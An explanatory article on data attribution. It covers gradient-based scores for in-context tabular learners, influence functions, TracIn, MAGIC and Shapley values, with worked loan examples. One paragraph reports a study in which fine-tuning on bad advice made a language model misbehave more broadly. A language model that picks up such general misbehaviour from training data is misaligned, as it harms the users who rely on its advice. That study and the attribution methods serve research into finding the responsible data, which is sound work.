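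For a single attention average with yes-or-no labels, $(1-p_i)$ never changes the signed ranking. Points labelled 1 have positive scores and points labelled 0 have negative ones, and within each group both measures grow in size with the attention share. Sorting by size alone can give the wrong order. With shares of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25 and labels 1, 1 and 0, deleting the first point changes the prediction by 0.375 and deleting the third changes it by 0.25, but their gradient scores are 0.15 and −0.19, so sorting by gradient size would rank the wrong loan as most influential. A model that averages several attention heads can also get the signed ranking wrong, because a point may have a large share in one head and a small one in another.

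In a large table most attention shares are small, and the first-order score for a row with 1% of the attention is 99% of its deletion effect. The score is much less accurate for rows that dominate a prediction, which are often the ones a user wants to find. Benihaddadene and colleagues derived a similar rule for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. In their rule, the leading term of the deletion effect is the first-order score divided by one minus the row's leverage, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for that row depends on the row's own label. In the attention learner, the derivative of the prediction with respect to a row's label is exactly the row's attention share, so the two rules have the same form.

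The estimate's accuracy also depends on which output number is differentiated. Suppose the true answer for the query is 1. The loss is then $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51, and the first-order estimate is that deleting point 1 would raise it by 0.24/0.6 = 0.40. Deleting the point actually reduces the predicted probability of the right answer to zero, which makes the loss infinite.

In a full model, a backward pass also includes a row's indirect effects through other rows, because the chain rule adds up the contributions from every layer where the removal weight appears. But it includes these effects only to first order, and $1-p_i$ is no longer the exact correction. Liaw and colleagues warn that such linear estimates can understate the effect of deletion, and they use higher derivatives to recover part of the missing effect.

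### Labels, embeddings and integrated gradients

The derivative of the prediction with respect to a point's label measures how the prediction would change if that label changed. In the three-point learner, these derivatives are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Correcting point 2's label from 0 to 1 would raise the prediction by exactly 0.3, because the prediction is linear in the labels. A bank fixing a clerical error needs this number because the loan stays in the table. The label derivative doesn't show whether a point currently pushes the prediction up or down, and all three derivatives are positive here.

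Small changes to a label are harder to interpret in real classifiers. According to Jäger and colleagues, TabPFN-3.5 converts each class label into a learned vector at the input and uses the labels again in its final attention step. A label halfway between "default" and "repaid" corresponds to a mixture of two vectors, and no such mixture occurred in pretraining. Numerical targets pass through a linear projection instead, so small changes to them make sense.

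Gradient-times-input turns such derivatives into contributions by multiplying each one by its input's current value and adding up the products for all the numbers that belong to a point. The sum is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the point's input to zero, so its interpretation depends on what a zero input represents.

| Score in the three-point learner | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
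|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out contribution | +0.600 | −0.257 | −0.067 |
| Removal-weight score $g_i$ | +0.240 | −0.180 | −0.060 |
| Label derivative | +0.600 | +0.300 | +0.100 |
| Label derivative × label, coded 0 or 1 | +0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Label derivative × (label − 0.5) | +0.300 | −0.150 | −0.050 |

With labels coded as 0 and 1, points 2 and 3 appear to contribute nothing. Measuring the labels from 0.5, which is equivalent to coding them as −1 and +1, gives both points negative scores. Measuring them from the prediction, 0.6, gives $p_i(y_i - f)$, which equals $g_i$. The removal-weight score is therefore gradient-times-input with the labels measured from the model's prediction.

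The same problem is harder to notice with an embedding, the vector that represents a row or token inside the network. A row whose key is all zeros has an attention score of 0, but it still receives some attention because $e^0 = 1$. Normalisation can also make gradient-times-input useless. TabPFN-3.5 rescales its feature embeddings to a standard size right after computing them, so multiplying an embedding by 0.9 before this step changes nothing downstream. Gradient-times-input computed before the rescaling is therefore practically zero for every row, however important the row is.

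Integrated gradients, introduced by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan in 2017, replaces the single derivative with an average along a path. The user chooses a baseline $x'$ that stands for missing information, and the method moves in a straight line from there to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_k = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k}\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

The contributions of all coordinates $k$ add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the full difference between the two predictions. This fixes the main problem with a single derivative, which reflects only the slope at one end. But the integral has no general formula, so a program evaluates the derivative at many points along the path, and each point needs its own forward and backward pass.

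For tables, Benihaddadene and colleagues used 32 steps and a baseline that replaces the row of interest with padding. In their tests, the scores agreed poorly with the effects of deleting rows. If each row has its own path, a context of 4,096 rows takes 131,072 forward and backward passes, whereas leave-one-out takes 4,097 forward passes. They reported that this method, leave-one-out and DemoShapley all took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as their own fast method.

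Integrating the derivative along the path of a single removal weight, from $w=0$ to $w=1$, gives exactly the leave-one-out effect, which one forward pass without the row would give with less computation. Moving all rows along one shared path needs only 32 forward and backward passes in total, but it causes a problem in the three-point learner. If all three points fade at the same rate, their shares stay the same and the prediction stays at 0.6 until nothing is left. Meanwhile, the derivative for each point grows in proportion to $1/(1-w)$, so the individual scores grow without limit as one adds steps. Leaving some attention on a position outside the context avoids this.

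### What a backward pass costs

Attention takes two large matrix multiplications in the forward pass, one for the scores and one for the weighted averages, and four in the backward pass. A linear layer with frozen weights takes one in each direction, because backpropagation can skip the derivatives with respect to those weights. The backward pass therefore takes between one and two times as much computation as the forward pass, and the whole calculation takes between two and three times as much. The higher figures apply to large contexts, where attention dominates, but these ranges hold for any number of context points. Liaw and colleagues rely on a classical result that, for any computation built from arithmetic operations, finding the gradient takes at most a constant factor more computation than the forward pass.

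Memory is often the tighter limit. A forward pass alone can discard most intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. The main transformer of TabPFN-3.5 represents each row with 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits each, one such vector for each of a million rows takes about 2 GB, and backpropagation needs several vectors per row from every layer. Programs can store the results of only some layers and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which adds roughly one more forward pass of computation.

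Storing the context speeds up repeated predictions but is of limited help in scoring the context points. A backward pass that stopped at the stored keys and values would be quick, but it would treat the representations of the context rows as constants. In the three-loan example from the start, it would include loan A's direct effect on the applicant but omit A's effect on the representations of B and C.

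One backward pass also gives gradients for only one output number, while rerunning the model after each deletion gives new predictions for every query in the batch. The table compares the two methods for 1,000 past loans.

| What the bank wants to know | Deletion | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Each loan's effect on one applicant | 1,001 forward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Each loan's effect on the average validation loss | 1,001 forward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
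| Each loan's effect on each of 1,000 applicants | 1,001 forward | 1 forward, 1,000 backward |
| Each loan's effect on the prediction of its own label | 1,001 forward | 1 forward, 1,000 backward |

An average is a single number, so the size of the validation set hardly matters. If the bank wants separate scores for each applicant, and a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, deletion takes less compute once the number of applicants exceeds about half the number of loans, and it is also exact. In the test for mislabelled data (the last row of the table), every loan serves as its own query, so plain backpropagation loses its advantage in one of the most common uses of such scores. Forward-mode differentiation, which follows one input's influence on all outputs at once, doesn't help because it takes one pass per loan, as many as deletion, and gives only a first-order estimate.

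When the gradient takes little compute, one can combine it with deletion. The bank could rank all 1,000 loans with one backward pass, then delete the 50 with the largest scores one at a time. This would give exact effects for the loans whose linear estimates are likely to be least accurate. Liaw and colleagues did this with a prompt of 12 short passages, using first derivatives to pick the most influential passage and then measuring the exact effect of removing it.

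### Preprocessing and ensembles

A removal weight inside attention reproduces deletion only if attention is the only way rows affect one another, and in tabular models it usually isn't. *TabPFN-3* describes estimators that use the context rows to rescale columns, replace values by their quantiles and, in some cases, add components from a singular value decomposition (a summary of the main directions in which the data vary). TabPFN-3.5 drops the quantile transformations and the decomposition, but still standardises each column and ranks every cell among the context values of its column.

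Suppose one customer's income is entered as a thousand times its true value. This inflates the column's mean and spread, so standardisation squeezes all the other incomes together. Deleting that row restores the differences between them. A removal weight that acts only in attention leaves the squeezed values in place, so the gradient score misses that part of the deletion's effect. The ranks are much less sensitive, since deleting one of 1,000 rows moves any other row's rank by about a thousandth at most.

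The preprocessing can also use the removal weights, because a weighted mean or a weighted rank changes smoothly with the weights. Derivatives with respect to the cell values are less useful here. A small change to an income usually doesn't change its rank, so the derivative of the rank is zero.

Software is a further obstacle. The TabPFN classifier has a separate mode that lets gradients through to the input table, and *Support differentiable_input on TabPFNRegressor* (lujiazho, 2026) proposes the same for numerical targets. Both use minimal preprocessing and reject categorical columns. The proposed version also turns off polynomial features, which depend on a step that gradients can't pass through, and treats the mean and spread of the targets as constants. A bank with columns for occupation or region could not use either mode as it stands. If it dropped those columns to compute gradient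 scores, the scores would apply to a different model from the one that makes its predictions.

Deletion involves a similar choice between repeating the preprocessing for each changed context and keeping the old statistics. *When, Where, How* (2026), a paper on choosing which rows to label next, used both approaches while testing the effect of adding rows. With TabICL, the hypothetical contexts shared preprocessing statistics, and a run took 48 seconds on small datasets and 145 on large ones. With TabPFN, each context was preprocessed separately, and the paper attributes the longer times of 253 and 437 seconds to this. A test that compares gradient scores with deletion results must handle preprocessing the same way for both, or it will mix the error of the linear estimate with the effect of the preprocessing.

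Ensembles cause less trouble. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the program can run the estimators one after another and add up the results. TabPFN-3.5 therefore needs eight backward passes by default instead of one, and the compute for deletion grows by the same factor. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) reports up to 32 estimators for wide tables with TabPFN-3, each using at most 200 columns. The estimators transform or rearrange the table differently, so their embeddings of a given row don't match and their embedding gradients can't simply be averaged. They can all share a removal weight, though, because it is a single number.

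### Models that show their weights

Some models make part of this calculation unnecessary. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) introduces KernelICL, which replaces the last layer of TabICL with an explicit weighted average of the context labels. The weights come from a kernel, a simple formula for similarity. With the Gaussian kernel, a row's weight is proportional to $\exp(-\gamma \lVert q - k_i \rVert^2)$, where $q$ and $k_i$ are the embeddings of the query and the row, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

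The distance between a query and a context row is meaningful only if their embeddings lie in the same space. TabICL treats context rows and queries differently, so the same row would get a different vector in each role. KernelICL therefore runs the context rows through the last stage a second time as queries, which can double the embedding time for large tables. Miftachov and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 batches of synthetic datasets.

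On 55 classification datasets, the Gaussian version reached an average accuracy of 82.87%, compared with 83.05% for a single TabICL model and 83.33% for TabICL's ensemble. The difference in ranking was not statistically significant. Making the weights readable thus reduced accuracy only slightly, but the weights are spread over too many rows to give a short list of relevant cases. Miftachov and colleagues measured this spread by perplexity, which equals $k$ when $k$ rows share the weight equally. With the Gaussian kernel, it averaged 28.6% of the context, equivalent to 286 loans out of 1,000. Using only the five nearest rows reduced it to 0.28% but lowered accuracy to 81.28%.

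The last layer has the same form as the three-point learner, so we can calculate the effect of deleting a row from the layer's weights, without a backward pass. If the embeddings stay the same, the leave-one-out contribution of row $i$ under the Gaussian kernel is exactly $p_i(y_i - f)/(1-p_i)$. When 286 loans share the weight equally, each has a share of about 0.35%, so even the uncorrected gradient would be almost exact for this layer.

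The embeddings change, however, because they depend on the whole context, including its labels. A loan with almost no weight in the last layer may still have changed the representations of loans with large weights. A later version for the ICML conference, *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, drops "interpretable" from the title and claims only "prediction-layer inspectability". A backward pass through all layers includes the effects in earlier layers to first order, so it can estimate the effect of a loan that acts mainly through other loans better than the visible weights can.

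## Why is the same estimate harder for data a model was trained on?

A backward pass reaches every context point of an in-context learner because they are all inputs to the prediction. If the bank instead trains an ordinary neural network on its loans, those loans are not inputs to the prediction, so a backward pass from the prediction never reaches them. Loan 17 affected the prediction earlier, by contributing to perhaps a few dozen of the thousands of weight updates in training. Each of those updates changed the starting point of every later one.

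A removal weight can still define the score. Here $w_i$ multiplies loan $i$'s training loss by $1-w_i$, so the loan counts fully at 0 and not at all at 1. With $\theta$ for the trained weights, the chain rule splits the derivative of a prediction $f$ into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top \, \frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w_i}.$$

An ordinary backward pass gives the first factor. The second factor is how the trained weights would shift if loan $i$ counted slightly less, and it is much harder to compute. One can compute it either by working out how the minimum of the training loss moves or by following the effect through the training run.

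### How the minimum moves

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to neural networks. The derivation starts from the average training loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$, where $z_i$ is loan $i$ with its outcome. It assumes that training has reached the minimum $\hat\theta$, where the gradient $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero. With removal weight $w$ on loan $i$, the minimum moves to a new point $\theta_w$, where

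$$\nabla R(\theta_w) - \frac{w}{n}\nabla L(z_i, \theta_w) = 0.$$

For small $w$, the new minimum is close to the old one. The first term is then approximately $H(\theta_w - \hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. In the second term, one can replace $\theta_w$ by $\hat\theta$, because the error is of order $w^2$. Solving for the shift gives

$$\theta_w - \hat\theta \approx \frac{w}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

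Setting $w = 1$ extends this straight line to full removal. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a query $z_q$ gives the estimated rise in that loss when loan $i$ is absent:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

The Hessian measures how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Suppose 1,000 loans went to 10 fishermen and 990 clerks, and a model has one weight per occupation, which it uses as its prediction. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the best weights are the two groups' average outcomes, and the Hessian's diagonal entries are their shares of the data, 0.01 and 0.99. Let $r$ be the prediction for a loan minus its outcome. The formula estimates that deleting a fisherman's loan shifts the fishermen's weight by $r/10$ and that deleting a clerk's loan shifts the clerks' weight by $r/990$. The true shifts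 are $r/9$ and $r/989$. Without the inverse Hessian, both estimates would be $r/1000$.

The estimate for the fisherman is 90% of the true effect. An attention learner's estimate is also 10% too low for a row that receives a tenth of the attention, because the leverage is 0.1 in both cases.

When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian for a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, all training images with the same label as the query appeared helpful, although many were harmful. With the full formula, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, which had not fully converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. They retrained that network from its existing weights, which avoids the variation a random start would add.

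They also used the scores to diagnose a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from a training set of about 20,000 patients, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

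### The cost of the inverse Hessian

The Hessian of a network with 10 million weights has $10^{14}$ entries, which take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting a matrix takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of its width. Koh and Liang avoided constructing the matrix. A program can multiply the Hessian by a vector in about the time of one gradient computation, and if the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1, repeating the step

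$$u_{k+1} = v + (I - H)\,u_k$$

brings $u$ ever closer to $H^{-1}v$. Starting with the query's gradient as $v$, one runs this procedure once per query and then takes the dot product of the result with every training gradient.

The estimate converges slowly for weights that few data points constrain. In the example, the clerks' part is almost exact after two terms, while the fishermen's part reaches only 63% of its final value after 100. Large networks can need thousands of terms. A faster alternative, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and assumes a simple structure within it. Roger Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 to compute influence functions for language models with billions of weights, but its assumptions introduce errors that more computation can't remove.

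Even with a perfect inverse, finding the most influential examples requires computing the gradient for every candidate. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) estimates that doing this for all the training data takes about as much computation as one pass of training, which often costs more than $1 million for a large language model.

Training also rarely ends at a minimum. The Hessian may then have zero or negative eigenvalues, so researchers use damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible. The constant works like an extra penalty on changes to the weights, so the result estimates a slightly different removal effect. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the inversion by sampling weights and estimating influence from statistics of the loss.

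For in-context learners, another way to avoid these computational demands is to apply the influence formula to a small surrogate model whose Hessian is easy to invert.

### TracIn and the steps of training

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, followed the training run instead. Their method, TracIn, starts from a single update. If step $t$ uses loan $i$ with learning rate $\eta_t$, the weights change by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)$. To first order, the loss on the query therefore falls by

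$$\eta_t\, \nabla L(z_q, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t).$$

The product is positive when the step that fits loan $i$ also improves the prediction for the query. TracIn adds up these products over all steps that used the loan. Computing them exactly would mean going through the whole run again, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(i, q) = \sum_{k} \eta_k\, \nabla L(z_i, \theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(z_q, \theta_k).$$

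The formula does not use a Hessian. On MNIST, the first-order estimate for a single step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the scores less accurate. The choice of checkpoint also affects which errors are easier to find. In an image classifier, the 30th checkpoint was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and the 150th was better for finding mislabelled trucks.

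TracIn credits each loan with the progress made during the training steps that used it, but ignores how later steps would have differed without it. Two identical loans therefore both get credit, even if deleting either one would change little. Garima and colleagues regard this as an advantage over leave-one-out, since the two copies are influential together, but it is an error for someone who wants to predict the effect of a deletion.

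The scores were good at finding mislabelled data. The researchers changed a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, and ranked the images by how much each one influenced its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer of the network.

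### Retraining as a noisy yardstick

Suppose an applicant's predicted risk varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and deleting loan 17 lowers the average prediction by 0.1 points. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.05 points takes 3,200 training runs with the loan and 3,200 without it.

Researchers therefore usually delete many points at once and check whether the scores predict the combined effect. They draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data $D$, retrain without each one, and compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for a query:

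$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left( \Big[\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big]_{j=1}^{M},\; \big[f(D \setminus S_j) - f(D)\big]_{j=1}^{M} \right).$$

Here $f$ is the query's loss and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. A score of 1 means that the method ranked all the deletions correctly, and random scores would average 0. Papers report the average over many queries. Because the subsets are random, a high LDS does not guarantee accurate predictions for deleting the ten highest-scoring examples together, which is the deletion a user is most likely to try.

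Larger deletions reduce the problem of noise but don't eliminate it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ about retraining into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

The second part comes from random starting weights and data order, and no attribution method can reduce it. Retraining several times on each subset averages it out, which suits a bank choosing data for its next model. For an auditor asking how loan 17 affected the model already in use, it is better to fix all the random choices, so that the missing data is the only difference between runs.

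In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting the whole distribution of outputs that training could produce. An average over training runs can miss some effects. For example, adding a loan to the training data might make an applicant's predicted risk vary more from run to run without changing its average. They also found that influence functions emerge as a limit of differentiating through the steps of training, without the usual assumption that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). This may help explain why influence functions give useful results for neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

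### How close current methods come

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the error in influence functions comes from a poor approximation of the inverse Hessian. Its method, ASTRA, runs the repeated procedure described above but uses EK-FAC to rescale each step, which speeds up progress for weights that few data points constrain. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. Restricting the calculation to directions of high curvature lowered the LDS, so the low-curvature directions, which converge slowly, matter for accuracy.

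ASTRA was tested by retraining on 100 random halves of the data, with repeated runs to average out the noise. For GPT-2, an early language model, this meant fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when scores were averaged over several trained models. The gain over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional network, where EK-FAC reached only 0.25. A better inverse helps considerably, but the scores still misrank many deletions.

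MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced, computes the derivative through the entire training run, where each state of the model's weights and optimiser depends on the previous state and a batch of data. It starts with the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the final state and works backwards through the updates. At each update, it loads the earlier state and the batch, computes how the data weights affected the loss through that update, and carries the derivative back one step. Adding up these contributions gives the exact derivative for every training example. This corresponds to a single backward pass in an in-context learner, but it goes through thousands of updates.

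Storing every state would take too much memory, so REPLAY, the algorithm underlying MAGIC, stores only a few and recomputes the others. For a run of $T$ steps, the number of stored states is proportional to $\log T$, and the computation takes about $T + T\log T$ steps. In practice, each query to MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all the random choices and deleted random sets of 1% of the data. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. Its scores fell as they deleted more of the data, up to 20%, because even an exact derivative gives only a linear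 estimate.

The estimate also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard training procedures do not respond this way. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest differentiating only through the steps after the first few hundred, but this leaves out the effect of the data used in those early steps.

The main obstacle is the compute needed for each query. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use the linearity of differentiation to score any weighted combination of queries in one pass through training. They run a limited number of passes on well-chosen combinations and estimate each query's scores from the results. An extra forward-mode pass, an idea they credit to Sam Gunn, supplies the information needed to separate the queries again.

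Their two methods choose the combinations differently. MAGE is designed to reproduce the numerical scores as closely as possible, which favours queries with large scores. SPELL gives all queries equal weight and is designed to achieve a high LDS. The results for 500 queries, measured against 300 retrained models, show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the saving.

| Method | Passes through training | LDS, image classifier | LDS, fine-tuned language model |
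|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| MAGIC on 50 of the queries | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

These figures are for deleting 1% of the data. At 5%, MAGIC's score fell to 0.78 for the image classifier but stayed at 0.996 for the language model. For the language model, only the 2,048 text passages used for fine-tuning could be deleted, and fine-tuning started from the same pretrained weights each time. The effect of removing data appears to be closer to linear in fine-tuning than in training a network from scratch.

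MAGIC's 0.96 and ASTRA's 0.6 are not directly comparable, because MAGIC's test deleted 1% of the data and fixed the random choices, while ASTRA's deleted half the data and averaged over those choices. Still, MAGIC's results show that an exact first derivative can predict the effects of small deletions almost perfectly. Much of the difficulty with training data is therefore in computing the derivative, whereas the main weakness of gradient scores for in-context learners is the linear estimate itself.

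### Are the high-scoring examples relevant?

People often use influence scores to find the examples that taught a model something. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model on the full text and another on the text without the sentences containing that property. They kept the test questions that only the first model answered correctly, because the removed sentences should include the ones responsible for those answers. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed.

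The models resembled GPT-2 and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, or word fragments. In the largest run, filtering reduced accuracy on words like "anymore" that normally need a negation from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on facts fell by only three or four percentage points from around 20%, so the models could often recover a fact without seeing any sentence that mentioned both of its entities.

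The scores found relevant sentences much more often for some properties than for others. The share of relevant sentences in the top ten reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about 50% for negation words and a rule about word order in questions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it reached 35% with one body of text and 26% with Wikipedia. Both figures are far above chance in a pool of 5 million sentences, but most of the listed sentences did not state the fact. BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no gradients, found the reflexives every time, matched the best influence method on word order in questions, and did worse on the rest.

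These figures come from a ranking that subtracts each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. A user who has only the model's output cannot compute this difference. Ranking by influence on the right answer alone worked about as well for facts and two of the constructions, but not for negation words or reflexives.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were less directly related. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". With Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, and 22%, including some of the same sentences, were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date. The researchers attribute the fragments' high scores to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

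A low share of relevant sentences could therefore mean that the method picked the wrong sentences or that the model learned from indirect evidence. Only retraining without the high-scoring sentences could distinguish these explanations, but the experiment removed sentences by property rather than by score. The comparison between methods is clearer. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent, and plain gradient similarity, which omits the Hessian as TracIn does, was the weakest. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be noise.

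Scores can also be useful without matching any property a person would look for. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examined fine-tuning on bad advice, which can make a language model misbehave more generally. Examples with high EK-FAC scores tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing training examples by influence changed the rate of misbehaviour more than choosing them by a language model's ratings of wrongness, potential harm and similar qualities.

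### When no single example matters

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT reported in *Nature Communications* that single training examples have less effect on image generators as the dataset grows, which they call attribution decay. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author*, with enough data, removing any single image, or even every image by a given artist, often leaves the generated picture unchanged. They trained one model on public-domain works by 744 artists, and Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows one of that model's pictures next to the versions it would have produced with each artist left out in turn.

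According to The Art Newspaper (2026), someone could use this finding to argue that an output cannot infringe an image's copyright if removing the image does not change the output. This argument relies on leave-one-out, so it has the same weakness with data that repeat one another. A picture may not depend on any one of the 744 artists, but there would be no picture if all of them were removed. Shapley values would divide the credit among them. This does not settle whether copyright law should depend on either measure.

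Attribution decay is also a problem when ranking training data. A gradient method always returns a list of the ten most influential images, even if deleting any of them would have no visible effect. In-context learners are less prone to this when their attention is selective, as TabICLv2's was in the test with a single anchor row.

### Prompts as a proxy for training

Because in-context learners are much easier to study, one can also use a prompt to estimate the effect of training. In *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) put one training example into the prompt as a demonstration and scored it by the share of test questions whose correct answer became more likely. This requires only forward passes and no access to the weights.

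The idea draws on theoretical work showing that, under simplifying assumptions, attention to a demonstration has the same effect as a small training step on it. Jiao and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those from gradient products, using two language models with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights. When training examples and test questions came from the same collection of instructions, the rank correlations were 0.73 and 0.54. When the training examples were ordinary questions or raw text instead, they were between 0.07 and 0.21.

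A further experiment took one real training step on each example and measured the change in the test answers, to find where the agreement broke down. The gradient products still predicted that change well across tasks, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.88, but the prompt scores did not. So putting an example in the prompt and training on it have similar effects only when the example resembles the test question.

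Within the same task, prompt scores worked almost as well as gradient scores for choosing fine-tuning data. On a standard test of instruction-following, the model won 62.3% of comparisons after fine-tuning on the best selection by prompt scores and 64.0% after fine-tuning on the best selection by gradient scores. However, the gradient scores in this study were computed without an inverse Hessian, as in the weakest method Sindlinger and colleagues tested, so the correlations do not establish how well a prompt would predict the result of retraining.

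## When does a gradient equal a Shapley value?

Leave-one-out contributions, Shapley values and gradients agree when no data point affects how much another adds. They differ when points interact, and even the simplest interactions show how.

### Fixed contributions and pairs

Suppose that each point $i$ adds a fixed amount $a_i$ to the value, whatever else is in the context:

$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} a_i.$$

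Adding point $i$ raises the value by $a_i$ regardless of which points are already present, so its leave-one-out contribution and its Shapley value are both $a_i$. Let $x_i$ be the fraction of the point that is present, which is one minus the removal weight. If a fraction $x_i$ adds $a_i x_i$, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is also $a_i$. One backward pass then gives all the Shapley values exactly.

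Next, suppose that each pair of points adds a further amount $b_{ij}$ when both are present. This amount is negative if the points repeat each other and positive if each makes the other more useful. Deleting point $i$ also removes its share in every pair, while in a random order it arrives after point $j$, and so receives credit for $b_{ij}$, only half the time. This gives

$$\text{LOO}_i = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} b_{ij}, \qquad \phi_i = a_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} b_{ij}.$$

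Leave-one-out counts the whole interaction for both points, and the Shapley value gives half to each.

For example, suppose two context points each contain the answer to a question. The model uses each one independently with probability 0.9, and answers correctly if it uses at least one. Its probability of answering correctly is 0.9 with one point and 0.99 with both, so $a_i = 0.9$ and $b_{12} = -0.81$. Each point has a leave-one-out contribution of 0.09 and a Shapley value of 0.495.

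### The multilinear extension

A gradient requires a value for partly present points, and $v$ covers only whole ones. In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen filled the gap by treating $x_i$ as the probability that point $i$ is present, independently of the others, and taking the expected value:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq D} \Big[\prod_{j \in S} x_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - x_j)\Big]\, v(S).$$

This function is the multilinear extension of $v$. With pairwise interactions, its derivative is

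$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} b_{ij}\, x_j.$$

The derivative equals the leave-one-out contribution at full presence, where every $x_j = 1$, and the Shapley value at half presence, where every $x_j = 1/2$.

The result for full presence holds for any value function, because $f$ is linear in each $x_i$ separately. The result for half presence can fail once three or more points interact. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the derivative at any point on the diagonal, where all the presences equal the same number $t$:

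$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t, \dots, t) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the average marginal contribution of point $i$ when each other point is present with probability $t$. At $t = 1/2$ all subsets have equal weight, which defines the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value. Owen proved that the Shapley value is the average of the derivative over the whole diagonal:

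$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt.$$

The key step in the proof is that the integral of $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$ from 0 to 1 equals $1/\big(n\binom{n-1}{s}\big)$, which is the weight Shapley's formula gives to a subset of size $s$.

Adding a third point that contains the answer separates all three scores:

| Score of each point | Two points | Three points |
|---|---|---|
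| Gradient at full presence (leave-one-out) | 0.09 | 0.009 |
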